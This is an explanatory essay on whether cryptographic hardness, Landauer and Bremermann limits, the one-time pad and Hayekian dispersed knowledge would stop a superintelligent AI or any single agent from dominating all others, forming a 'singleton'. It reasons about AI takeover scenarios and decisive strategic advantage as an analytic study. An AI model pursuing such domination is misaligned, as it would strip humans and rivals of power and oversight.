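# Whether Physical Limits on Information Transfer and Cryptography Prevent Any Single Intelligence from Dominating Others

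## What the argument claims, and the terms it needs

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a single intelligence could ever gain control over all others, human and artificial. Some think it could, through recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI makes better AI, which in turn improves AI further. An AI that did this might get too far ahead for others to catch up. Other writers think the nature of information rules this out. They argue that keeping a secret takes much less effort than uncovering it, and that much of what people know never reaches a central authority in usable form. They conclude that even a vastly superior intelligence would have to live among others whose secrets it could not uncover and whose actions it could not control.

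The answer matters because the two outcomes carry different risks. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that compares the two expectations, describes a world under one supreme AI as subject to that AI's whims, with its makers getting only one chance to give it good goals. If power stays divided, one bad AI cannot ruin everything, but no one has enough power over the rivals to stop an arms race between them.

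### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the case against domination has three premises, an intermediate step and a conclusion:

1. Hiding information costs far less than finding it. Anyone with an ordinary computer can scramble a message in a moment, and an attacker without the key would need more computing power than the world has. Greater intelligence does not close the gap.
2. Knowledge suffers loss or delay when it moves from one mind to another. Connections carry a limited amount per second, signals take time to arrive, and people cannot put into words everything they know how to do.
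3. To dominate all others, an agent must know most of what they know and intend, or must direct what they do in detail.
4. By premise 1, no agent can learn what the others choose to hide. By premise 2, no agent can gather in time even what the others would gladly share.
5. Therefore no agent can dominate all others.

Premises 1 and 2 are independent of each other. Premise 1 concerns people who are trying to keep something from the would-be ruler, while Premise 2 would hold even if every subject reported to the ruler regularly and honestly. Both premises are about information, but the conclusion is about power, so the argument needs Premise 3 to connect the two.

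The argument is meant to cover minds far beyond human ones, so it depends on the claim that more intelligence would not overcome the limits. *Universal Limits on Intelligence* states the most general form of this claim, which is that the limits come from computation, logic and physics and so apply to all evolved and engineered minds, however intelligent they are.

### Who makes it

The half of the argument about secrets comes from the cypherpunks, a loose movement of programmers and activists who gathered around an email list in the 1990s and wanted privacy to rest on mathematics instead of law. In *Cypherpunks*, Julian Assange called encryption the "one hope against total domination", meaning domination by states. Transhumanist writers, who favour using technology to extend human abilities, and anarchist writers later saw encryption as a defence against superintelligent AI too. The half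 about knowledge comes from economics, where Friedrich Hayek used it to argue against central planning.

Some writers in these circles think people must work to keep power divided, because nature alone won't do it. Lincoln Cannon (2024), in *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, calls centralised power the greatest threat to humanity's future. He recommends decentralisation as the defence, with the help of blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep in step without a central owner. He thinks giving a government more power to fight a hostile AI would only make things worse, because such an AI would want to capture a strong government. The LessWrong forum post *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention* warns that a power with a secret, exclusive method of breaking codes could take over, and so calls for research on codes to stay as public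 as possible.

Other writers reach a similar conclusion without relying on cryptography. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan points out that many models from many factions have reached similar capabilities, and he expects a balance of power among them. *God Hates Singletons*, a December 2023 essay in the magazine Palladium, argues that internal politics prevent any mind or state from staying united enough to rule everything for long.

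### Singletons and decisive advantages

The word "singleton" in these titles comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

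Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A coalition of states would also qualify if it acted as one agency and no member could break away to challenge it. Bostrom even allows singletons with no ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour one another over everyone else. Once enough people follow the code and can check on each other, the rest have a selfish reason to join, and a sufficiently detailed code could then coordinate the whole world.

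A singleton can also leave a great deal of local freedom. It might contain a huge variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as basic security. But a singleton cannot have an independent power within reach, so a world government on Earth would not count as one if self-governing space colonies existed nearby.

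Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and pointed to the long historical progression from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. But he conceded that wider use of cryptography may make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong centralised control. He did not extend this concession to singletons that take the form of a loose federation or a shared moral code.

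A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an agent could create a singleton. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, in which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether something confers such an advantage depends on the circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

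An actor can have such an advantage without using it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and may have held a decisive advantage for some of that time, but it did not found a world state.

### Bits, keys and one-way functions

Premise 1 depends on cryptography, the craft of keeping messages secret. Cryptographers measure secrets in bits. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten bits can identify one item among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and each additional bit doubles that number.

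Encryption uses a key, a string of bits that works like the combination of a safe, to turn a readable message into gibberish. The recipient uses a key to turn it back. The method can be public as long as the key for reading stays secret. An attacker can try every key, but a common key length is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need roughly eleven trillion years to try them all, several hundred times the present age of the universe. Lengthening the key by one bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. Premise 1 generalises this imbalance between the attacker's work and the user's.

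A good code must also resist attacks faster than trying every key. For this, cryptographers use one-way functions, which are quick to compute and infeasible to reverse. Multiplication is the usual example. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product alone in any practical length of time.

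The investment firm Pebblebed explains on its blog that a problem is "hard", in the technical sense, when there are very strong theoretical reasons to doubt that any computing entity, however smart, can solve it efficiently. Sound codes, on this account, rely on such problems for their security. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so the security of a code usually rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a given mathematical problem has no fast solution.

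### Two kinds of security

A code that depends on a hardness assumption offers computational security, which means it resists attackers who have limited computing power and use known methods. The intercepted text contains enough information, in principle, to work out the message, but these attackers cannot do the computation required.

Information-theoretic security is stronger. It holds against unlimited computing power, because the intercepted text carries no information about what the message was. A one-bit message is enough to show how. Let 1 stand for "attack" and 0 for "wait", and let the sender and the receiver share one secret bit, chosen beforehand by a coin toss. If the secret bit is 0, the sender transmits the message as it is; if the secret bit is 1, the sender flips it. An eavesdropper who intercepts a 1 could be looking at "attack" with a secret bit of 0 or at "wait" with a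 secret bit of 1, and the coin makes these equally good explanations. Whatever odds the eavesdropper gave to an attack before the interception, the odds are the same afterwards:

P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

A bigger computer does not help, because no computation can recover the message without the key. Longer messages work the same way, with a new random key bit for each bit of text.

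This security requires a key as long as all the messages the two parties will ever exchange. They must get the key to both ends in secret and can never use any part of it twice. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no scheme can achieve the same perfect secrecy with a shorter key. These requirements are hard to meet, so almost all internet traffic relies on computational security instead. Neither kind of security protects an endpoint, the device or person that holds the message or key in readable form.

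### Channels and what they lose

Premise 2 uses the idea of a communication channel, which is anything that carries information from one place to another, such as a cable, a radio link or a conversation. Every channel has a capacity, the number of bits it can carry reliably per second, and a latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival. Sending eight trillion bits, about what a small hard drive holds, over a line that carries a billion bits per second takes two hours and thirteen minutes. Engineers can raise capacity by laying more cable, but they can't reduce latency below the time light takes to cover the distance. For a message to Mars, that is between about three and twenty-two minutes, depending on where the planets are.

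A rough calculation shows how capacity affects central control. Suppose a billion people each notice ten bits of information per second that matter for some decision and that nobody else notices. If the centre can take in a billion bits per second, it misses at least nine-tenths of this information. It could use summaries, but these leave out details, and the centre may not know in advance which ones it will want. This is lossy transfer, in which part of the knowledge being passed on does not arrive.

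People can use some knowledge without being able to state it fully. Philosophers and economists call this tacit knowledge. A cyclist, for example, can keep a bicycle upright without being able to say how. Such knowledge never enters the communication channel, so a faster channel does not help transfer it.

### What "prevent" and "dominate" can mean

The thesis that limits on information prevent any single intelligence from dominating others can mean several things, because "prevent" and "dominate" are both imprecise.

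"Prevent" could mean that the limits make domination impossible for any agent, at any time, with any resources. A more modest claim is that they make domination harder, so that an agent could achieve it but might need more computers, soldiers or effort than it would be worth. Or the limits may only delay domination, which still matters if rivals use the time to catch up. Which of these claims cryptography can support depends on the kind of security. Computational security makes a code harder to break, or delays the break if an eavesdropper stores today's messages and reads them in twenty years. Only information-theoretic security, or a law of physics such as the speed of light, could support a claim of impossibility, and then only for the particular thing it covers.

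"Dominate" is just as ambiguous. It could mean reading every secret, which premise 1 directly argues against. It could mean directing every action, down to what each farmer plants, which is where premise 2 applies. Or it could mean defeating every rival that challenges the agent, which is the sense closest to a singleton and to a decisive strategic advantage. Neither of those two definitions requires reading others' secrets, so the argument depends heavily on premise 3.

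A hypothetical island has fifty villages and no contact with the outside world. One government has the only army, the only port and the only power station. The villagers encrypt their letters so well that the government cannot read any of them, and it does not know how each farmer decides what to plant. It therefore does not read every secret or direct every action, so the argument succeeds if domination means either of those. Yet the government taxes every village, cuts the electricity of any village that starts building a fort, and wins every fight. Encryption has not prevented domination in the sense of defeating every rival, and in that sense the island is a small singleton.

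Now suppose six villagers use their encrypted letters to plan to seize the power station. A government that could read the letters would arrest those six. This government cannot identify them, so it has to put a garrison in each of the fifty villages. Encryption therefore increases the number of soldiers the government needs to dominate the villages, and may make domination impossible if the army has only enough for thirty garrisons.

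## The case that unbreakable codes keep power divided

Cryptography's strongest advocates think it puts part of human life beyond any ruler's reach, rather than just making it more expensive to control. Assange gave the idea its best-known wording in 2012, when he wrote that the universe "believes in encryption". He compared this to the discovery that the laws of physics allow an atomic bomb, which nobody could be sure of before the Manhattan Project. In the same way, he argued, our universe happens to let an individual encrypt a message so well that a superpower cannot read it, even with all its resources.

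Assange draws a political conclusion from this because he sees states as systems of force. In his view, taxes, rents, court fines and copyrights all rest on the threat of violence. He concedes that states have already used their control of cables and satellites to intercept internet traffic on a huge scale, but argues that "no amount of coercive force will ever solve a math problem". He concludes that people could use encrypted links to form regions free of state control, even where the state owns the cables.

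In *The Universe Believes in Encryption*, Micah Lee (2014) restated the claim with two conditions. He wrote that breaking a code is as impossible as travelling faster than light if the key stays secret and the mathematics has no flaw. This comparison overstates the security of the codes in everyday use, because nobody has proved that they lack a fast method of attack, whereas faster-than-light travel would contradict a well-tested theory. Lee acknowledged that spy agencies might know of secret flaws.

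These hopes predate Assange's book. Timothy May's *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988) predicted that people would soon trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal names. Governments would then lose much of their ability to tax and regulate, much as medieval guilds lost power after the invention of printing. May expected criminals to benefit too, and foresaw markets for assassinations, but he did not think this would stop the change. Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) turned this prediction into a plan. The cypherpunks would write privacy software and give it away, since Hughes believed that no one could destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system.

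### Why more intelligence might not help

The cypherpunks were thinking of governments, but William Gillis, an anarchist and transhumanist writer, applies similar reasoning to machines in a response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He objects that thought experiments about superintelligence often depend on unlimited computation. In one, an AI sealed in a box works out the laws of physics by pure thought, then the likely planets, then the species that built it. Gillis finds this absurd and complains that such stories rest on an unstated assumption that P equals NP.

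P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. A guessed key can be checked efficiently, so if P equalled NP, the key could also be found efficiently, though "efficient" in the theorist's sense can still mean impractically slow. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Gillis argues that if they do differ, a superintelligence faces many of the same limits as everyone else. It cannot crack certain codes, and it can only predict people approximately, because brains are intricate and people react to one another. Its predictions might work well in ordinary cases but fail in unusual ones.

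Pebblebed reaches the same view from computer science. In a 2025 essay, it objects that arguments about dangerous AI usually assume the machine has godlike computing power, then ask only how it would act on its calculations in the physical world. Complexity theory is the study of how many steps problems require. It considers every possible method of solving a problem, including methods nobody has thought of, so a proof that a problem is hard would hold on any computer of the kinds engineers know how to design. One of Pebblebed's examples is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start.

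That example also exposes a weakness in the argument. No known method quickly finds the shortest route in every case, yet ordinary software finds routes within a few per cent of the shortest for thousands of cities. A ruler who wants to predict a population may likewise do well enough with approximate answers, but a codebreaker usually can't. With a sound code, a key that has 127 of its 128 bits right produces gibberish and gives the attacker no hint that it was close. Gillis's limits on computation therefore protect messages much better than they protect people from prediction.

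Even for messages, a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that codes are secure. It would show only that certain problems are hard in some cases, but a code is secure only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find.

### The energy needed to try every key

If a code has no flaw, an attacker can do no better than try keys one after another. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so going from 128 bits to 256 multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹²⁸. In the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of this kind, the longer key requires fourteen rounds of scrambling for each block of data instead of ten, which is about 40 per cent more work for the user.

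Physics puts a price on the search. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the computer's temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An ideal machine that erases one bit for each key it counts through, and uses no energy to test the keys, would need 2ⁿ times Landauer's minimum. For comparison, the world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second.

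| Key length | Possible keys | Minimum energy at room temperature | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁸ joules | about 14 hours of world energy use |
| 192 bits | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 1.8 × 10³⁷ joules | about 1,500 years of the Sun's output |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules | about 3 × 10²² years of the Sun's output |

By this measure, a civilisation would have enough energy to count through all 128-bit keys, but testing them would take far more. Computers in 2012 used about a billion times Landauer's minimum for each operation, and testing a key takes about a thousand operations. At those rates, testing every 128-bit key would take more energy than the world uses in a billion years. But these are engineering limits, which a superintelligence might push back.

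The 256-bit search is out of reach even for the ideal machine, because it would need the entire lifetime energy output of nearly three trillion stars like the Sun, more stars than our galaxy contains. Cooling the computer to about three kelvins, the temperature of empty space, cuts the energy needed by a factor of about a hundred, but this is still far more than a civilisation with a single star could supply. *The Doghouse*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2009), repeats an older calculation for a machine this cold. The energy of a typical exploding star, excluding the energy carried by particles called neutrinos, could run a 219-bit counter through all its states. The other 37 bits multiply the energy needed by 2³⁷, so counting through all 256-bit keys would take on the order of 100 billion such explosions. Schneier took these figures as strong evidence that no computer made of matter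 will ever complete the search.

### Reversible computing and quantum search

Cypherpunks asked early on whether anything could get around the energy limit. In April 1996, Jack Mott told their mailing list that trying every 256-bit key would take the energy of 509,485,193 average supernovas, which roughly matches Schneier's figure if neutrinos are included. May named reversible computing as one theoretical way around the limit in his reply, *Re: key bit lengths* (1996). In *Re: septillion operations per second* (2001), Ian Goldberg told another cryptography list that Schneier's explanation was incorrect because of reversible computing.

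Landauer's minimum applies to erasure, after which a machine can no longer recover its earlier state. Adding one to a counter erases nothing, because a machine that reads 8 can always step back to 7. A computer built entirely from reversible steps like this could in principle test a key, undo its working and move on to the next key without being subject to Landauer's minimum. Nobody has built a reversible computer that could search for keys on a useful scale, but physics allows one, and the energy table does not cover it.

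Physics also limits the speed of computation, even for reversible machines. Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's relation between mass and energy with quantum uncertainty and calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at this limit and using one bit per key, would get through all 256-bit keys in under two and a half minutes. With 512-bit keys, it would need about 5 × 10⁷¹ years. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but even if one existed, users could restore their safety by doubling the key length.

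Quantum computers could find a key in fewer steps. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities in about √N steps. A 128-bit key then takes around 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, so it gives only about as much protection as a 64-bit key gives against an ordinary computer. At a billion steps per second, one quantum computer would still need nearly six centuries, and a hundred of them would finish only ten times sooner. A 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is why Schneier thought it safe even from quantum computers.

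Theorists have proved that no quantum method can beat Grover's algorithm by more than a small factor when the possibilities have no structure to exploit. Real codes do have structure, and an attacker who finds a way to exploit it can avoid the exhaustive search. In theory, quantum computers can already do this for codes that rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Moderately longer keys would not protect those codes, so their users need to switch to post-quantum cryptography.

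### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a code that no shortcut can break. It extends the coin-toss scheme for "attack" and "wait" to whole messages. Shannon's proof that it is secure takes only a few lines. The message m, the key k and the intercepted text c are each n bits long. The sender computes c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ means flipping each message bit whose matching key bit is 1.

For any given c and any message m, exactly one key would have turned m into c, namely m ⊕ c. The sender picked the key at random, so this key had a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. That is true for every message, so the overall probability of seeing c is also 1 in 2ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause from the probability of its effects:

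P(m | c) = P(m) × P(c | m) / P(c) = P(m) × 2⁻ⁿ / 2⁻ⁿ = P(m)

An attacker who tries every key recovers every possible message of that length. For a four-letter encrypted text, one key gives "FLEE" and another gives "STAY", and the attacker cannot tell from the text which is correct. The proof therefore holds however intelligent the attacker is, even for a superintelligence.

Shannon also showed that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages, which is why the key has to be so long. Suppose there were fewer keys than messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt the text with every key and list the results. The list would have at most one message per key, so it would leave out some possible messages, which the eavesdropper could then rule out.

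This is a nuisance for two people. If they exchange a gigabyte a day, they use up a one-terabyte drive of key material in under three years and must then meet again or trust a courier. It is much worse for a large group, because each pair of members needs its own key. A thousand people who all want to talk privately to one another need 499,500 separate pads. They also have to destroy each page after use so that it is never reused. During the Second World War, Soviet producers issued some key pages twice, and American codebreakers in the Venona project used the duplicates to read part of the traffic.

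The pad alone also doesn't prevent forgery. An attacker who knows where an order says "attack" can flip the right bits in transit to make it say "wait" (padded to the same length) without learning the key. Users therefore need a separate check on each message. Some checks resist attackers with unlimited computing power and use only a little extra secret key.

### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution uses quantum physics, rather than a courier, to give two parties a shared secret key. In the original scheme, published by Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard in 1984, the sender encodes each random bit in the polarisation of a single particle of light. For each bit, the sender chooses at random between two settings, either vertical and horizontal polarisation or the two diagonals. The receiver doesn't know these choices and measures each particle in a randomly chosen setting. Afterwards,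 the two publicly announce their settings, but not their bits, and keep only the bits for which the settings matched.

An eavesdropper has to measure the particles before the users announce their settings. She guesses the setting wrong half the time, and measuring in the wrong setting disturbs the particle. If she intercepts and resends every particle, about a quarter of the kept bits will disagree. The users check for this by comparing a sample. If they compare 100 bits, her chance of causing no disagreement is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, about three in ten trillion. If the error rate is low enough, the users compress the remaining bits into a shorter key about which she knows almost nothing.

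The result is a fresh key whose secrecy does not depend on assuming that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. But the users still need a short secret shared in advance, or some other reliable way to confirm whose announcements they are hearing, because otherwise an attacker could sit between them and run a separate exchange with each. They also have to trust the equipment. In 2010 researchers showed that they could take control of the detectors in commercial systems by shining bright light into them.

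Quantum key distribution over long distances also assumes that relay stations can be trusted. Optical fibre absorbs so much light that links beyond a few hundred kilometres generally pass through these stations, which hold the key in readable form. Someone who controls the fibre, such as a hostile ruler, can also cut it or keep measuring the particles so that no key gets through. Quantum physics lets users detect this interference but doesn't prevent it.

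### From secret messages to coalitions

Secrecy alone does little to limit a ruler's power. For it to keep power divided, weaker parties must also act together. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of force and fifty rivals have 3 each. The rivals have 150 units in total, but at least 34 of them must join forces to outweigh the ruler. A rival who moves alone will lose, and a ruler who reads everyone's letters can arrest the organisers while the group is still small. Three cryptographic tools are meant to help the rivals.

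Private communication lets the rivals plan without outsiders reading their messages. *The Revolution Will Be Encrypted (2023)*, an essay in the Berkeley Journal of Sociology, argues that it also helps psychologically, because people who know that nobody is listening stop policing themselves.

Authentication stops the ruler from sending false orders in a rival's name. In a digital signature scheme, each member signs with a private key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. Forging a signature without the private key would mean solving a problem that is believed to be hard.

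Cryptographic commitments help rivals who are afraid to move first. Each rival writes down a decision, adds a long random number, passes both through a one-way function and publishes the result. Nobody can work out the decision from the result, and the rival who published it cannot later substitute a different one. Once enough rivals have published, they all reveal their decisions together. They can also split the key to a shared fund into 50 shares, so that any 34 holders can open it and 33 cannot, whatever their computing power.

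Assange applied the idea to whole countries in *How Cryptography Is a Key Weapon in the Fight against Empire States* (2013), arguing that smaller states could use codes to fend off larger ones. An extract on the site of the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net includes "solidarity between groups with common cause" among the things that cryptography can protect. Coding Rights quotes him comparing cryptography's role for organisations on the internet to the role of armies in keeping states from taking one another over.

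Gillis's version requires less of the weaker side. He thinks humans need not outthink a superintelligence if together they are unruly and dangerous enough that it would lose too much by fighting them. He also thinks new technology helps them, because it gives resisters more ways to attack and a ruler more to defend.

Cryptographic tools protect messages, but several steps of the argument depend on more than that. The members also have to keep their devices and keys out of the ruler's hands, use a network the ruler cannot switch off, and choose trustworthy allies. A signature proves that a message came from the holder of a certain key, but an informer who joins the group also has a valid key and can read whatever the others read. Hughes admitted that privacy in general extends only as far as "the cooperation of one's fellows".

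Similarly, cryptography can enforce only some commitments. A program can confiscate the deposit of a member who breaks a promise to pay, but it cannot make a general send troops. Secrecy also doesn't add to the rivals' strength. If the ruler in the example had 200 units of force, all fifty rivals would lose even with perfect codes and perfect trust.

Rulers can use unbreakable codes too. Finn Brunton's *Keyspace* (2011) reconstructs Assange's theory of power, in which a ruling conspiracy is measured by how much its members can communicate in secret. On that theory, good codes would strengthen a secretive government, or an AI coordinating many copies of itself, just as they strengthen dissidents. Anyone arguing that codes keep power divided therefore has to show that they help the weak more than the powerful.

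*The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, gives the best reasons to think that unbreakable codes keep power divided. Encryption is cheap, needs no rare materials and is easy to share, so a person with few resources can hide a message from a state. People who want encryption to serve the powerful have to design systems for that purpose, and those systems often fail, as did the Clipper chip, a US government device of the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities. But Rogaway warns that whether encryption divides power depends on the system around the code. In identity-based encryption, for instance, a person's email address can serve as the public key, and a central authority issues everyone's secret key, so whoever controls that authority can read everyone's messages.

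WikiLeaks, which Assange founded to publish leaked documents, tested part of the argument. In July 2010 it posted a 1.4-gigabyte file named "insurance", encrypted with a 256-bit key. Brunton interprets the file as a deterrent, meaning that someone would release the key if something terrible happened to the organisation. Anyone could download the file but nobody could read it without the key, so seizing one copy would have achieved nothing. When Amazon removed WikiLeaks from its servers that December, supporters kept the site online by hosting thousands of copies. But in the same month Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Bank of America began to block donations, which they could do without decrypting anything. Assange wrote that WikiLeaks then had to live on its reserves for nearly two years.

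## The case that knowledge cannot be gathered in one place

Cryptography protects only what people choose to hide. The second half of the argument against domination concerns what people would gladly tell a ruler, and it comes from a dispute among economists about central planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that if a single mind had all the relevant facts about resources, techniques and preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. But no single mind ever has them all, because they exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people.

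Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might gather the best scientific knowledge, but he thought they could not gather knowledge of particular times and places. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a warehouse has spare stock. A shipper uses this kind of knowledge to earn a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty.

Much of this knowledge goes out of date before a planner can act on it. It also disappears in statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. A ministry's table may show two depots with 500 sacks of cement each, even though one depot is next to the building site and the other has a leaking roof. Hayek concluded that the person who is there should decide.

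That person still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought prices supply it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. Hardly any of them know about the mine, but each needs to know only the price. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that passes on only the most essential information.

His argument depends on where the facts are, not on how well planners reason, so it also applies to a superintelligence that has no better access to those facts than a ministry does. It is weaker against an AI with a camera in every depot, which would know about the leaking roof.

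### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described a harder case, in which the person on the spot could not report everything even to a ruler who listened all day. Polanyi called this unreportable knowledge tacit and said that we know more than we can tell. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he recalled a Hungarian factory that had imported a machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian factory lacked the skill to run its own and did not produce a single flawless bulb for a year.

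Polanyi thought that tacit skills, which people cannot fully put into words, pass from master to apprentice by example, so it may be possible to learn them by observation. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face, yet computers learned to do it from large collections of labelled photographs. An AI that learns a skill this way can also pass it on by exact copying, which no human master can do. Tacit knowledge is therefore hardest to gather in one place when nobody has recorded the skill, or when it depends on sensations that no instrument detects.

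### Whether a computer could plan an economy

Gillis, the anarchist writer who used the limits of computation to argue against Bostrom, extends Hayek's argument to machines. He writes that even a "superintelligent Stalin" could not allocate resources to perfectly satisfy the desires of billions of complicated brains.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had answered the original argument long before. In the 1930s he proposed that planners find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In an essay published in 1967 he said a computer could solve the equations directly in less than a second. He came to see the market as a slow calculating device from before electronics, though he conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

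The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated the size of the calculation in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He considered linear programming, a method for finding the most valuable output that limited resources allow. With the best algorithms he knew of, the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to decide. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 11, and increasing n a thousandfold multiplies it by about 30 billion.

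The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan for 12 million quantities in one second. But the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow. With a thousand places, the number of quantities rises to 12 billion, and computing a single plan takes about a thousand years. Computing only the right prices was no easier, as far as anyone knew.

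In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had been more hopeful, treating planning as a computing task whose difficulty can be measured. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that Cockshott's fast method only adds up the resources a given plan requires. It does not choose what to make or which technique to use, and those choices require the most computation.

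Shalizi still described the difficulty as one of "scale, not principle", and large planning problems have become much faster to solve. One production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made the solution roughly 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it roughly 43,000 times faster again. In 2018 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose number of steps grows as about n^2.37. At that rate, Shalizi's thousand-year plan would take about five months, although the method's overheads make it impractical on real machines. An AI that is good at mathematics might find practical methods that are faster still.

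Better algorithms do not help with false data. Soviet managers lied to planners about their stocks and capacity because a factory that admitted to spare capacity got a higher target. Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for this. Lange's computer could solve the equations only after someone had supplied the numbers, which Hayek argued nobody could do.

Modern firms collect far more of those numbers than Soviet ministries did. *Big Tech is Soviet* (2026) discusses Hayek's kind of argument alongside Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski's book *The People's Republic of Walmart*, which treats giant companies as working examples of planning. According to the essay, planning from above goes wrong when experts devise a sophisticated solution and the authority imposes it at scale without enough feedback from the people affected. The authority then discovers new problems that it cannot handle.

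A planner could split the calculation among many processors, each responsible for one part of the economy. Shalizi points out that each processor would then resemble a firm, and the mismatches between them would resemble those of a market. So efficient planning may require decentralised decisions, but power could still be centralised, because one ruler could own all the processors.

### What information theory rules out

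Hayek and Polanyi argued from examples. Information theory gives exact limits on what a centre can learn, and these limits hinder a ruler less than the examples suggest.

In 1948 Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as the users like at any rate below a noisy channel's capacity, and that no coding can do so above it. For a line that flips each bit with probability p, the capacity per transmitted bit is:

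C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the line flips 11 per cent of bits at random, the entropy H(p) and the capacity C = 1 − H(p) are both about 0.5. An official must therefore send at least about 2,000 bits to deliver a 1,000-bit report reliably, whatever code they use.

A machine ruler trying to gather what people know would probably be limited most by how fast they can speak. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits per second, with little difference among the 17 languages they measured. If all eight billion people talked at once, their words would convey about 310 billion bits per second, which a single modern optical fibre can carry. A sufficiently large computer could listen to them all, as no human dictator could, but it would still learn only about 39 bits per second from each person's speech.

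The data-processing inequality limits what the centre can do with a report after it arrives. Let X be the facts, Y the report and Z anything the centre works out from the report alone. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X, and the inequality is:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose a field is equally likely to be flooded, damp, dry or parched, so specifying its condition takes two bits. The village clerk reports only "wet" or "dry", which takes one bit. Even a superintelligence could not tell from the word "wet" alone whether the field is flooded or damp.

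But the centre can also look at a satellite picture, which is a second report that does not pass through the clerk. And the inequality limits what can be learned to what the data contain, which may be more than people have noticed in them. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained an AI to tell men's eyes from women's in photographs of the retina, which eye doctors had not known how to do. A superintelligence might similarly learn much more from a population's purchases and movements than people realise they are giving away.

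Rate-distortion theory covers approximate knowledge. It gives the smallest average error, D, that a description of R bits per item can achieve. If the items follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², and error means squared error, then:

D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

Each additional bit per item cuts the mean squared error to a quarter, which halves the typical error. Suppose village harvests have a standard deviation of 8 tonnes. With no report from a village, the centre guesses the average and is typically wrong by 8 tonnes.

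| Bits per village | Mean squared error (tonnes²) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 8 tonnes |
| 1 | 16 | 4 tonnes |
| 2 | 4 | 2 tonnes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 tonne |
| 10 | 0.00006 | 8 kilograms |

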